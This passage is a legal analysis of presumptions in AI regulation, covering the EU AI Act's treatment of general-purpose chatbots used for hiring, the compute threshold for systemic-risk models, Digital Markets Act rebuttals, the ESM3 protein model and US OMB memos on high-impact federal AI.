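A provider can rebut the presumption only by excluding the use in its own written statements. It cannot do so by proving that no customer has ever ranked an applicant with its chatbot, and it does not have to prove that its customers obey the exclusion. The Commission doesn't discuss technical blocks. A chatbot that refused to compare applicants could hardly be used to rank them, which ought to help the provider, but a company that relied on the block without also excluding the use in writing would be taking a risk.

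Because the absence of an exclusion is part of the condition, a lawyer could also read the paragraph as a two-part trigger with no rebuttal. The difference would matter where a provider's materials are ambiguous. If the exclusion is a rebuttal, an unclear one counts against the provider, but if its absence is part of the trigger, the authority has to show that the provider failed to exclude the use. The demand for clear limits in every document suggests that the Commission wants the provider to carry the burden of proof.

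Lawyers already disagree about how far the paragraph goes. Gowling WLG, another law firm, tells businesses that disclaimers will not work if people are realistically going to use the system for high-risk purposes. This advice goes further than the draft, which mentions foreseeability only for systems whose providers have not consistently excluded the use. It would also be hard to reconcile with Article 3(13), under which a use that the provider has clearly ruled out is misuse even if it is predictable.

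### The Council's version of 2022

The Council had proposed an earlier form of this rule. Its negotiating position on the AI Act, adopted on 6 December 2022, included provisions on general-purpose AI that the Commission's original proposal had lacked. SCL's *Council of the EU adopts position on Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary from a society for technology lawyers, reports that some requirements for high-risk systems would also have applied to general-purpose systems. An implementing act, a follow-up measure with more detailed rules, would have specified how they applied, after a consultation and an impact assessment.

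Article 4b of the Council's text covered general-purpose systems that may be used as high-risk systems or as components of them. Because the test was what a system could be used for, almost any chatbot built on a large language model would have met it. Article 4c exempted providers that explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in the instructions or other information that came with the system. The exclusion had to be made in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. A provider that learned of misuse also had to take proportionate steps to stop it.

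Article 4c was tougher on providers than paragraph 12 is. A large chatbot company almost certainly knows that some customers might use its product to sort applicants, so its exclusion would probably have failed under Article 4c. Under paragraph 12, the exclusion holds if the company's own materials are consistent, and the Commission does not consider what the company knows about its customers.

Industry objected even to the Council's version. BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, wrote that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach" and would cut Europe off from systems that use it in high-risk areas. That prediction remains untested because the final Act left out Articles 4b and 4c. Lawmakers instead put most of the new duties on the models, under separate rules. They kept a definition of general-purpose systems. Article 75(2), as adopted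 in 2024, required national authorities to cooperate with the AI Office when a general-purpose system that people can use directly for a high-risk purpose appears to break the rules.

Opponents of paragraph 12 can argue that lawmakers considered a default rule for general-purpose systems and dropped it. Supporters can reply that the dropped rule concerned what a system can do, whereas paragraph 12 applies the definition of intended purpose that lawmakers kept. They can add that Article 75(2) makes little sense unless some general-purpose systems are high-risk in their own right.

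The supporters are more persuasive on that point, but the 2026 amendments give their opponents a stronger argument. The European Union's ban on apps that make fake nude images covers systems intended for that purpose and, separately, systems that lack adequate safeguards and for which such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome. Lawmakers evidently can write a foreseeability test when they want one, but they did not put one in the rule for listed high-risk uses. In the same regulation, they revised the definition of safety components in regulated products and explained in the preamble that the provider determines a system's intended purpose. A company could argue that the Commission is stretching the definition of intended purpose when it attributes to a provider purposes the provider never stated.

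### When a customer changes the purpose

If a customer ignores an exclusion, Article 25(1)(c) determines who is responsible. Anyone who modifies the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The original provider stops being the provider of that specific system. The rule applies only to a system "which has not been classified as high-risk", so its effect depends on the presumption in paragraph 12. If the presumption stands, the company that sold the chatbot has the provider's duties, but if the company has rebutted it, whoever turns the chatbot to a high-risk purpose takes on those duties.

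What counts as modifying a purpose is less clear. A firm that builds a CV-ranking product on top of a chatbot and sells it has obviously declared a new purpose. But the intended purpose is the one the *provider* intends, and a customer does not change it by typing a question. The Act does not say whether it is enough for a manager to paste in a single CV out of curiosity, or for a personnel department to write the chatbot into its hiring procedure.

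Groups that disagree about much else have asked when a customer that puts a general-purpose system to high-risk use takes on the provider's responsibilities. BSA, a trade association for business software companies, argues in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) that *any* such use modifies the system's purpose. CDT Europe, a digital rights organisation, asked the European Commission to specify when the responsibilities transfer, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*. On BSA's view, an employer accidentally becomes the provider of a high-risk system if a curious manager tries a general-purpose one on a hiring task. With a higher threshold, nobody would have the provider's duties for the systems used in some real hiring decisions. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle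 the question.

### One employer and three versions of the same chatbot

In the earlier example, a firm bought a chatbot to help with letters, and its personnel department now pastes in CVs and asks which five people to interview. Suppose this happens in 2028, when the high-risk duties apply, and the chatbot has changed too much since 2027 to qualify for the protection for older systems.

The use is on the list. Annex III covers recruitment and selection, and *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (Osborne Clarke, 2026) names application filtering and candidate evaluation among the uses it includes. As with the benefits caseworker, it makes no difference that a manager makes the final choice. DLA Piper lists putting CVs into a standard format, finding duplicates and planning interviews as tasks that may fall outside the list. Choosing the best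 five candidates normally involves profiling, so the Article 6(3) exemption does not normally apply.

The chatbot company advertises an assistant for every team and does not exclude hiring, which its documents never mention. Under paragraph 12, it is the provider of a high-risk system from the first sale, even if no customer ever uses the chatbot to screen CVs. The hiring firm is only a deployer. It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and tell applicants that it uses such a system, but it does not have to prove that the chatbot works.

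This suits the firm but is close to unworkable for the company. Article 15 requires a provider to declare its system's accuracy in the instructions, so the company would presumably need figures for ranking applicants, marking exams, assessing benefit claims and many other uses. Gardhouse and colleagues add that measuring accuracy requires a standard for judging an answer correct, which many open-ended tasks lack. In their example, software that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, equity and local priorities, and no single allocation is clearly right. Most companies would rather write an exclusion, and the main effect of the presumption may be to get them to do so.

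The company now rules out recruitment in its terms, usage policy, manual and sales page, and shows no hiring examples anywhere. It also excludes the other Annex III uses, which it must do to keep the chatbot out of the high-risk class altogether. The personnel department still asks the chatbot for its five names. If that counts as modifying the chatbot's purpose, the department's firm becomes the provider.

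The firm must then set up risk management, write technical documentation, complete a conformity assessment and register the system. Article 10 also requires the training data to meet quality criteria, and the firm has never seen that data. It cannot realistically comply, so it has to stop or buy a hiring tool from a provider that accepts the duties. That outcome is reasonable if the firm knows the rules, but the personnel officer who pastes in the CVs may never have opened the usage policy. Until someone notices, neither company protects the applicants.

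A company's terms may forbid using its general-purpose AI system for recruitment, while its website offers a template for shortlisting candidates from a folder of CVs and its sales staff demonstrate the template to personnel managers. The Commission would disregard the exclusion, so the company is the provider of a high-risk system, and a firm that uses the template as advertised is a deployer. Such cases may be common, since DLA Piper observes that many providers of general-purpose AI explicitly market their products for recruitment, legal research and public sector decisions.

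The firm could still become the provider on a literal reading of Article 25(1)(c), because the company relied on its terms and never classified the chatbot as high-risk. The Commission's approach avoids this result, because a chatbot that was high-risk from the start has not changed its purpose. But the Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, so the firm would be prudent to keep a copy of the advertisement as evidence of the chatbot's original purpose.

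Two regulators may have to decide whether the exclusion is valid. If the company built the chatbot on its own model, the AI Office supervises the company, while the firm, as an unrelated deployer, answers to its national authority. If the AI Office found the exclusion valid and the national authority did not, each would conclude that the other was responsible for supervising the provider.

### Who should carry the duties

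Much of the argument about exclusions concerns what providers can know about how their systems are used. BSA says that providers may lack effective control over, or visibility of, what happens downstream, and it concludes that whoever chooses a high-risk use should be responsible for it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this argument. In its analysis, the rules that apply to an AI agent depend on the domain, the kinds of action the agent takes and whose rights those actions affect. These are mostly facts about the deployment, and a vendor of general software often won't know them.

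The employer, however, knows almost nothing about the model. Gardhouse and colleagues find that model providers generally have more expertise and resources, while deployers know the setting better. They also cite US software providers that shifted risk management onto end users, which can undermine risk management when those users have no practical control. An employer that becomes a provider through Article 25 is likewise responsible for managing risks over which it has no practical control.

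The employer and the company each have information the other needs. The employer can describe its use in a sentence, but the company has to provide documents and access to share what it knows. The amended Article 25(2) waives the duty to supply these, along with information about known limitations and failure modes, for a company that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Ruling out those uses can therefore move the duties for them to the employer while cutting off the information the employer needs to fulfil them. This seems to be the weakest part of the EU's scheme.

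One argument for the waiver is that a company required to support every forbidden use would have less reason to forbid any, and would be helping customers do something it had warned them against. Still, lawmakers could have kept a smaller duty, such as disclosing known failure modes, which takes little effort once the company has written them down. An employer might also rely on Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. That paragraph has no exception for suppliers that excluded high-risk uses, and it is unclear how it fits with the waiver.

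BSA complains that exclusions are too hard to make. It says the draft guidelines' treatment of intended purpose will "effectively eliminate the GPAI [general-purpose AI] system category". This is an exaggeration, because a general-purpose system with consistent exclusions stays out of the high-risk class. BSA would also exempt any system that its provider presents as general-purpose and not specifically designed for high-risk uses. Every company would add that statement as soon as the guidelines came out, and the presumption would have no effect.

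BSA makes a stronger point when it asks for examples of adequate exclusions. Limits must be concrete, but the Commission does not say whether "not for any use listed in Annex III" is enough, or whether the company must name recruitment, exam marking and the other listed uses in plain language. Naming them plainly would be better for job applicants, since few personnel officers know what Annex III is.

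A stricter approach would require a company to back its exclusion with action. The European Union did this for the nude image apps. A provider whose system could foreseeably make such images needs reasonable and adequate technical measures, and the regulation's preamble suggests filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. A hosted chatbot could in principle watch for batches of CVs similarly. However, fake nude images made without consent are always illegal, whereas ranking applicants is legal with safeguards, and a filter that blocked it would also hinder job seekers comparing two drafts of their own CV. The Council's 2022 text was a compromise between these positions, since it required a provider to act on misuse it found but not to prevent all misuse in advance.

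Agents make classification harder. Suppose the firm asks an agent to fill a vacancy, and the agent opens the inbox, ranks the applications and sends rejections, although nobody at the firm asked for a ranking. It is hard to say who modified the intended purpose, or when. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start with an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. That is sensible for a purpose-built recruitment agent, but the provider of a general-purpose agent can't list mailboxes that its customers have not yet connected.

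*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) would keep the purpose test but require precise, testable statements of intended purpose, including for generative systems. An auditor could check a statement such as "drafts job advertisements from a manager's notes and does not receive applications", while "assists with personnel tasks" is too vague to check. This requirement would considerably improve the documents for specialised products. It would do less for a general-purpose chatbot, because an accurate statement would have to say that people use it for nearly everything.

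Others doubt that purpose is the right basis for classification. Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023), in *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, argued that generative systems do not fit risk classes that assume a particular use, because they have no specific context of use and spread on an enormous scale. They proposed a separate risk category for such systems, with corresponding duties. Lawmakers later took a step in that direction by regulating general-purpose models separately, although whether a chatbot is on the high-risk list still depends on its purpose.

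In *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025), Coglianese and Crum think that uniform, prescriptive rules will not work because one system can perform so many functions. They instead favour *management-based regulation*, in which developers and users must identify and manage their own risks while regulators oversee them. Nobody would then have to decide whether a chatbot is "for" hiring. But the method depends on firms noticing their own risks, and a firm that bought an assistant to write letters may well plan only for the risks of letter-writing and overlook other uses, such as hiring.

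## The EU's computing-power presumption for large models

The EU AI Act also places duties on the provider of the general-purpose model inside a chatbot, whatever the chatbot is for. The heaviest duties apply to a *general-purpose AI model with systemic risk*, the Act's term for the most capable models. Failures of these models could affect the whole EU market or harm public health, security or fundamental rights on a large scale. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attackers.

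Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ *floating-point operations* (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication), regardless of how the model is used. For example, 10,000 chips running for 90 days, each averaging 40 per cent of a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the threshold. If the chips averaged only 10 per cent, the total would fall just below it.

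The AI Act uses computing power as a proxy for a model's capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced" models. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, justifies the step from capability to risk on the ground that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities. The European Commission therefore classifies a model as having systemic risk as soon as it has high-impact capabilities. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), a legal analysis, disputes that step and argues that a model must also pose systemic risk, which the Act defines separately, to be classified this way. The procedure in Article 52 favours the Commission's reading, because the provider has to argue that a highly capable model poses no systemic risk.

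### From notification to reassessment

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will meet it. Because companies reserve their chips well before a big training run, the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) expect providers to estimate the total computing power before the run starts. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method.

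A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold has to keep counting operations, because the Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the start of the large initial training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Further training could push a model that initially used 9 × 10²⁴ operations over the threshold a year after release.

With its notification, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission explains what it will accept in non-binding guidelines. The provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but must supply the evidence. The Commission asks for results on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, or forecasts of those results if training has not finished. It also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that bears on capability,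 including the model's design, its training data and the tools it is likely to use.

The Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider whose model used 1.2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations in training has a better chance of rebutting the presumption than one whose model used 5 × 10²⁶. It also assesses what counts as "most advanced" at the time of notification, so a model that would have led the field in 2023 could fail to qualify as high-impact today.

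The Commission rejects safeguards as a reason for leaving the class. If a provider has trained its model to refuse questions about weapons, for example, the Commission holds that the risk still exists and the provider must still manage it. This is sensible, since refusals can fail and a provider outside the class would have no duty to keep testing them. But it leaves few arguments for a provider that has conceded its model is highly capable. The Act allows such a provider to argue that the model is nevertheless harmless, but the Commission gives no example of an argument that would succeed.

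The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission intends to reject them, it must first send the provider a draft decision and hear its reply. If it accepts them, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. Under the Article 6(3) exemption, by contrast, the provider itself decides whether its rebuttal succeeds.

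The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, including the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the data, the types of input and output, test results, and the number of users. Another criterion is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market, which is presumed if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Even then, the Commission still has to weigh the other criteria.

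From six months after such a designation, the provider may ask the Commission to reassess the model, giving "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider can ask again after another six months. Article 52 provides no such reassessment for a model classified because it crossed the threshold. Its provider may present arguments "with its notification", but the Act sets out no procedure for a provider whose model later falls behind its rivals.

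Outsiders cannot easily find out whether any provider has tried to rebut the presumption. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but Article 52 does not require it to publish the notifications, the arguments or its answers. If a very large model is missing from the list, its provider may have won an exemption, or may have failed to notify the Commission, which can lead to a fine. The Commission's AI Office only recently gained the power to enforce these rules. Mätzler (2026) reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the power took effect.

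### Rebuttals under the Digital Markets Act

The EU has more experience with rebuttals of this kind in competition policy. The Digital Markets Act of 2022 imposes extra duties on *gatekeepers*, large companies whose online services connect businesses with consumers. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and runs a service in at least three EU countries. The service must also have at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, normally for three years running.

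As under the AI Act, a company that crosses these thresholds must notify the Commission and may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that it is an exception. The Commission may reject the arguments straight away if they do not "manifestly call into question" the presumption. If the arguments meet that standard, the Commission can open a market investigation.

When the Commission named the first gatekeepers in September 2023, it accepted without an investigation that Alphabet's Gmail, Microsoft's Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser were not important gateways between businesses and consumers, although all three were large enough to trigger the presumption. In February 2024, after investigating, it also decided not to designate Apple's iMessage or Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service. It decided the same for the advertising services of X and TikTok that May, and for X's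 social network in October after a separate investigation.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, failed to rebut the presumption for TikTok. It argued that its market value came mainly from China, that TikTok was a challenger to established networks, and that TikTok's users also had accounts elsewhere. The Commission rejected these arguments without opening an investigation, and ByteDance sued. In July 2024 the EU's General Court dismissed the case (T-1077/23). The court accepted that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018, but found that it had since grown to about half the size of Facebook or Instagram in the EU. It also took ByteDance's worldwide value as evidence that the company had the money to exploit that position. The court upheld the Commission's demanding standard of proof, under which raising some doubt about the presumption is not enough. ByteDance appealed.

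The same standard now appears in the AI guidelines, where the Commission will ask whether a provider's arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption of high capability, although the word "manifestly" is not in Article 52. In the Digital Markets Act, that word helps the Commission reject weak arguments quickly and investigate the difficult ones. The AI Act provides for no such investigation, so a model provider with a finely balanced case may lose where an online platform would have had its arguments investigated. The Digital Markets Act also gives the Commission 45 working days to decide on a complete gatekeeper notification, while Article 52 sets no deadline for its answer to a model provider.

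The competition cases suggest that a strict standard still leaves room for real exceptions, but they may be a poor guide to how often AI providers will succeed. Samsung could accept that its browser had many users and still argue that businesses did not depend on it to reach those users, because the gatekeeper test includes a separate criterion for the service's role in the market. For an AI model, the Commission mainly considers whether it ranks among the most capable, and computing power is fairly good evidence of that.

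### What a threshold for models can and cannot do

The threshold makes general-purpose models easier to classify because nobody has to predict what customers will do with them or interpret a sales page. A provider can tell from its computing budget whether a planned model will meet the threshold, and the answer does not change if a customer's personnel department later starts pasting in CVs. In Kaplow's terms, the rule costs very little to apply, since there are few such models and each provider already has the computing figure.

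Outsiders can't see that number, however. Companies usually keep their training figures secret, and the Commission relies on them to report honestly.

Classifying models by computing power is convenient, but it doesn't show which uses are risky. Suppose a firm's staff use a chatbot to pick five nurses to interview. Even if the underlying model is far over the threshold and its provider has thoroughly tested whether it helps with cyberattacks and weapons, that doesn't show whether it ranks nurses fairly. A small program that only scores CVs might need less than a millionth of the computing power and still wrongly reject thousands of people.

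The threshold identifies the few companies whose models could cause harm through many products at once. Those companies also have the expertise to test for such harm. Because this is a different function, the threshold cannot replace Annex III or the disputed rule for systems with many purposes. Employers get some indirect help, since a provider that finds a serious fault in its model may fix it for everyone.

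### Algorithms and the threshold

Computing power is a reasonable stand-in for capability only while companies get similar results from similar amounts of it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, gave evidence that they may not. He wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and he attributes this efficiency to rapid progress in algorithms.

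That figure is ten times the EU threshold, so it does not show that any Claude model falls outside the presumption. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as also saying that many of the models used "considerably less". Some could conceivably be near the EU threshold, but Anthropic has not published figures for individual models.

If the leading companies typically use *F* operations and a rival's methods are *k* times as efficient, the rival can match them and stay below the EU threshold when *F*/*k* is less than 10²⁵. With *F* at 10²⁶, the rival would have to be more than ten times as efficient as the leaders. That is a big gap, and the rival would need an even bigger one if the leaders use more computing power next year. For now the threshold probably includes models it shouldn't more often than it misses models it should include, because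 models well behind the best can still exceed 10²⁵.

The problem is greater for dangers that depend on a fixed level of ability. Suppose a model needs 8 × 10²⁵ training operations to become useful to someone planning an attack, and better algorithms cut that requirement by a factor of four each year. After one year the same ability takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and after two years 5 × 10²⁴, which is half the threshold. A model trained with that amount would be just as useful to the attacker, but better models would exist by then, so it would not count as one of the most advanced and would not have high-impact capabilities in the Act's sense.

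Changes in training have also made raw size less informative. After the large initial run, or *pretraining*, companies use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for good answers. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), an account of Kaplan's article, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet did almost equally well on the standard measure of pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. The EU rule suits this kind of training better than a limit on pretraining would, because it counts all the provider's training. But it counts operations, and a small amount of well-chosen extra training may add more ability than its share of the total suggests.

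Since June 2026, Anthropic has advised lawmakers to use the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. It had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California AI safety law. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that the higher threshold could miss strong models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news article. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

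Any count of the models above the threshold is uncertain for the same reason. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models it believed were over 10²⁵, and there must be considerably more now. Epoch had to estimate most of the figures from public clues, and McCandlish says outsiders have generally overestimated the computing power used to train Claude models. The Commission should have a more accurate count from the notifications, if companies send them.

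Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. Raising it would exempt models that have fallen behind but would still miss efficient new ones. Lowering it would cover those new models, but also many ordinary ones, whose providers would all have to file rebuttals.

The notification rules also have a gap. According to the Commission, a general-purpose model joins the class as soon as it matches the most advanced models, however little computing power its training took. But providers currently have to notify the Commission only about models above the threshold and some heavily modified versions of models already in the class. A very efficient developer could therefore be subject to all the duties without having to report its model. The Commission would have to notice the model and designate it.

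### A biology model that misses every trigger

ESM3 is a model for designing proteins. Given part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, it fills in the rest. It could help scientists develop vaccines and medicines, but it might also help someone make a disease more dangerous. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that its provider should have the duties that come with that classification, but that it apparently does not under the present rules.

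Their case for the danger is tentative. Using a seven-step model of a biological attack, they judged that ESM3 could make four steps easier, including designing the agent. They based these subjective ratings on ESM3's documentation and did not test them. Other researchers doubt that current biological tools add much to the real risk, because an attacker still needs materials, a laboratory and skill. However, one version of ESM3 is free to download, so its provider cannot stop someone it comes to distrust from using it.

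The legal argument holds whichever side is right about the danger. ESM3 took about 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of the threshold, but more computing power would not have changed the result, because Article 51 applies only to *general-purpose* models. The Act defines these as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. In its guidelines, the Commission normally expects such a model to have taken more than 10²³ operations to train and to generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 meets the computing-power criterion, but it generates proteins. The Commission chose language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It gives models of weather or physical systems as examples that normally fall outside the rules.

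Lawmakers clearly had biology in mind. Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the types of input and output to consider when designating a model, and the Act's preamble includes lower barriers to weapons development among the systemic risks. But the Commission can use Annex XIII only for a model that is already general-purpose. Because of the language criterion, the reference to biological sequences applies to almost nothing except language models that also handle biological data.

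Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the guidelines offer no clear route for bringing ESM3 into the class. This seems slightly too strong, because the Commission allows that a model can exceptionally be general-purpose without meeting the usual criterion, if it is general enough and does a wide enough range of tasks. ESM3 predicts structures, completes sequences and designs new proteins. Even its smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, and the preamble treats a billion parameters, together with large-scale training, as a sign of generality. Whether many different tasks within one science amount to a wide range is unresolved, but the Commission could decide that they do.

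If the Commission treated ESM3 as a general-purpose model, it could designate it immediately under the Annex XIII criteria. Qureshi and colleagues prefer this option, together with new guidelines that relax the language requirement or recognise generality within a single field. They also suggest amending the Act so that the Commission can designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose, and adding biological models to the EU's export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. An amendment would take longest but be the safest in court, because a designation based on a generous reading of "generality" would give the provider an obvious ground for a lawsuit.

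The Commission does not seem to be in a hurry. In February, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, based on an internal document, that the Commission had postponed further rules on the criteria for designating models with systemic risk. It can apply the existing criteria without those rules, but it would have to decide that designating a protein model is worth a dispute.

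## The US list of presumed high-impact uses and how agencies applied it

The US federal government also has a list of uses presumed to be high-impact, but it covers only the government's own AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and management, writes the list, and each agency checks its uses against it. An agency can rebut the presumption for a use, and it judges its own rebuttal, much as a provider does under the EU's Article 6(3) exemption.

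Agencies classify each use case separately. If one immigration office uses a language model to extract addresses from warrants and another uses the same model to write software, each use has its own entry and class. Agencies therefore don't have to identify a single purpose for the model. They usually buy the model from a company, which makes them deployers in EU terms, and they can ask their own staff how they use it.

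### From two classes to one

OMB first issued the list in March 2024 in memo M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The memo defined two classes of AI. *Rights-impacting* AI affected things like civil rights, equal opportunities and access to government services, and *safety-impacting* AI affected things like human life and critical infrastructure. Both definitions depended on whether the AI's output served as "a principal basis" for a decision. An appendix listed uses that OMB presumed to be in one class or the other, such as screening tenants, diagnosing patients and forecasting crime.

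In April 2025, under President Trump, OMB replaced that memo with M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It has a single class, *high-impact* AI. A use belongs there if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of six things:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
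- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including classified information

Merging the classes means agencies make one determination instead of two. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said in IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards* that agencies would find this much easier.

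M-25-21 presumes that uses in 15 categories are high-impact. They include patient diagnosis, safety-critical functions of infrastructure, identification of criminal suspects, risk assessments of foreigners who want to enter the country, and fraud detection in government services. OMB says the list is not exhaustive, so a use that isn't on it is still high-impact if it meets the memo's definition. Annex III, by contrast, must be amended to cover a use it omits.

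### What a rebuttal requires

Under M-24-10, only an agency's chief AI officer could rebut the presumption, and the officer could not delegate that decision. The officer needed a documented risk assessment of the particular system in its setting and had to send OMB the justification and evidence within 30 days.

M-25-21 requires much less. An "appropriate agency official" makes a determination by notifying the chief AI officer in writing that a use in one of the categories does not meet the definition. OMB does not specify what the notice must contain. The chief AI officer tracks determinations, can reverse them at any time, and gives them to OMB on request. A table at the end of the memo also lists a requirement to report determinations directly to OMB, but the paragraph it cites requires this only for waivers.

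| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting | High-impact |
| AI's role in a listed use | "Control or significantly influence" the outcome | "A principal basis" for the decision or action |
| Who can rebut | Chief AI officer only | An appropriate official, who notifies the chief AI officer |
| What the rebuttal needs | Documented risk assessment | Written documentation |
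| Report to OMB | Within 30 days | On request |
| Deadline for safeguards | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

Both memos require agencies to publish a summary of each determination and the justification for it. OMB promised detailed instructions and issued them for the 2025 inventories in *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), which set a date for publishing waivers and their reasons. For determinations, the guidance has a multiple-choice question on whether the use is high-impact but no field for explaining the answer, though some agencies publish their reasons anyway.

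Members of the public have no obvious way to contest a determination. According to a footnote in M-25-21, the memo governs only agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights or obligations for the public.

If a use stays in the high-impact class, the agency must follow minimum practices. It has to test the AI before deployment and write an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team reviews. It must then monitor the AI, train the operators, keep suitable human oversight, take feedback, and offer a human review and an appeal where appropriate. Agencies no longer have to tell people about adverse decisions and, where practicable, let them opt out of the AI, as M-24-10 had required. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices, and had to stop any high-impact use that did not comply.

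Agencies can avoid some or all of the practices in two other ways. The chief AI officer can *waive* one or more of them after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. *Pilots* are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. Where possible, people must be able to opt in and out of a pilot, and the agency should still apply the practices where practicable.

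A waiver is harder to get than a determination that a use is not high-impact. The chief AI officer must personally decide to grant it after a risk assessment, report it to OMB within 30 days, and recertify it every year. An official who worries about meeting the compliance deadline therefore has a good reason to argue that the use was never high-impact.

### A trigger that contains the conclusion

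Ullmann-Margalit's formula separates the fact that raises a presumption from the fact presumed, and M-24-10 kept the two apart reasonably well. If an agency used AI to "control or significantly influence" a listed activity, M-24-10 presumed that the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision with serious effects. An official could see that a tool influenced benefit decisions without knowing exactly how much, and the agency then had to justify leaving it out of the class.

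M-25-21 mixes the presumption with the definition of high-impact AI. Its list covers "AI that serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action" in each category, but being a principal basis is also the main element of the definition, and the one that agencies contest. On a literal reading, an official who thinks that a fraud detector is not a principal basis for any decision can conclude that the presumption never arose, so there is nothing to rebut and nobody to notify. The presumption then establishes only that the decision has a significant effect, which hardly anyone would dispute for policing or medical diagnosis. The memo also tells agencies to base final decisions on the definition in Section 6, but that section contains the list, and the definition is in Section 5.

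OMB probably did not intend the literal reading. Elsewhere, the memo requires a determination for uses "in these categories" that do not meet the definition, and a footnote explains that AI can be part of a high-impact process without being a principal basis for the result. These passages make sense only if the category alone raises the presumption. Otherwise, the determination procedure would almost never apply.

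An agency that follows the sensible reading marks its fraud detector as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". Under the literal reading, the agency can mark it "not high-impact", and an outsider can't distinguish it from a meeting scheduler by that label.

### Counting the rebuttals

Agencies publish their uses in yearly inventories, which OMB combines. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register rebuilt from OMB's machine-readable file, lists 3,611 uses for 2025. Agencies classed 445 of them (about 12 per cent) as high-impact, and determined that another 110 were not high-impact despite being presumed so.

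GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) also gives a total of 3,611 uses, but it counts 56 submitting agencies. AI Analytics counts 41, as does *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the Washington research institute Brookings. The agency figures in AI Analytics' table add up to 443 high-impact uses, so the other two presumably belong to agencies missing from the table. AI Analytics also warns that searching the file for "high-impact" overcounts these uses by 110, because the label for rebutted uses contains the same words.

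That overcount can be used to calculate the rebuttal rate. If agencies presumed 555 uses to be high-impact (445 + 110) and rebutted the presumption for 110, the rate is about 20 per cent.

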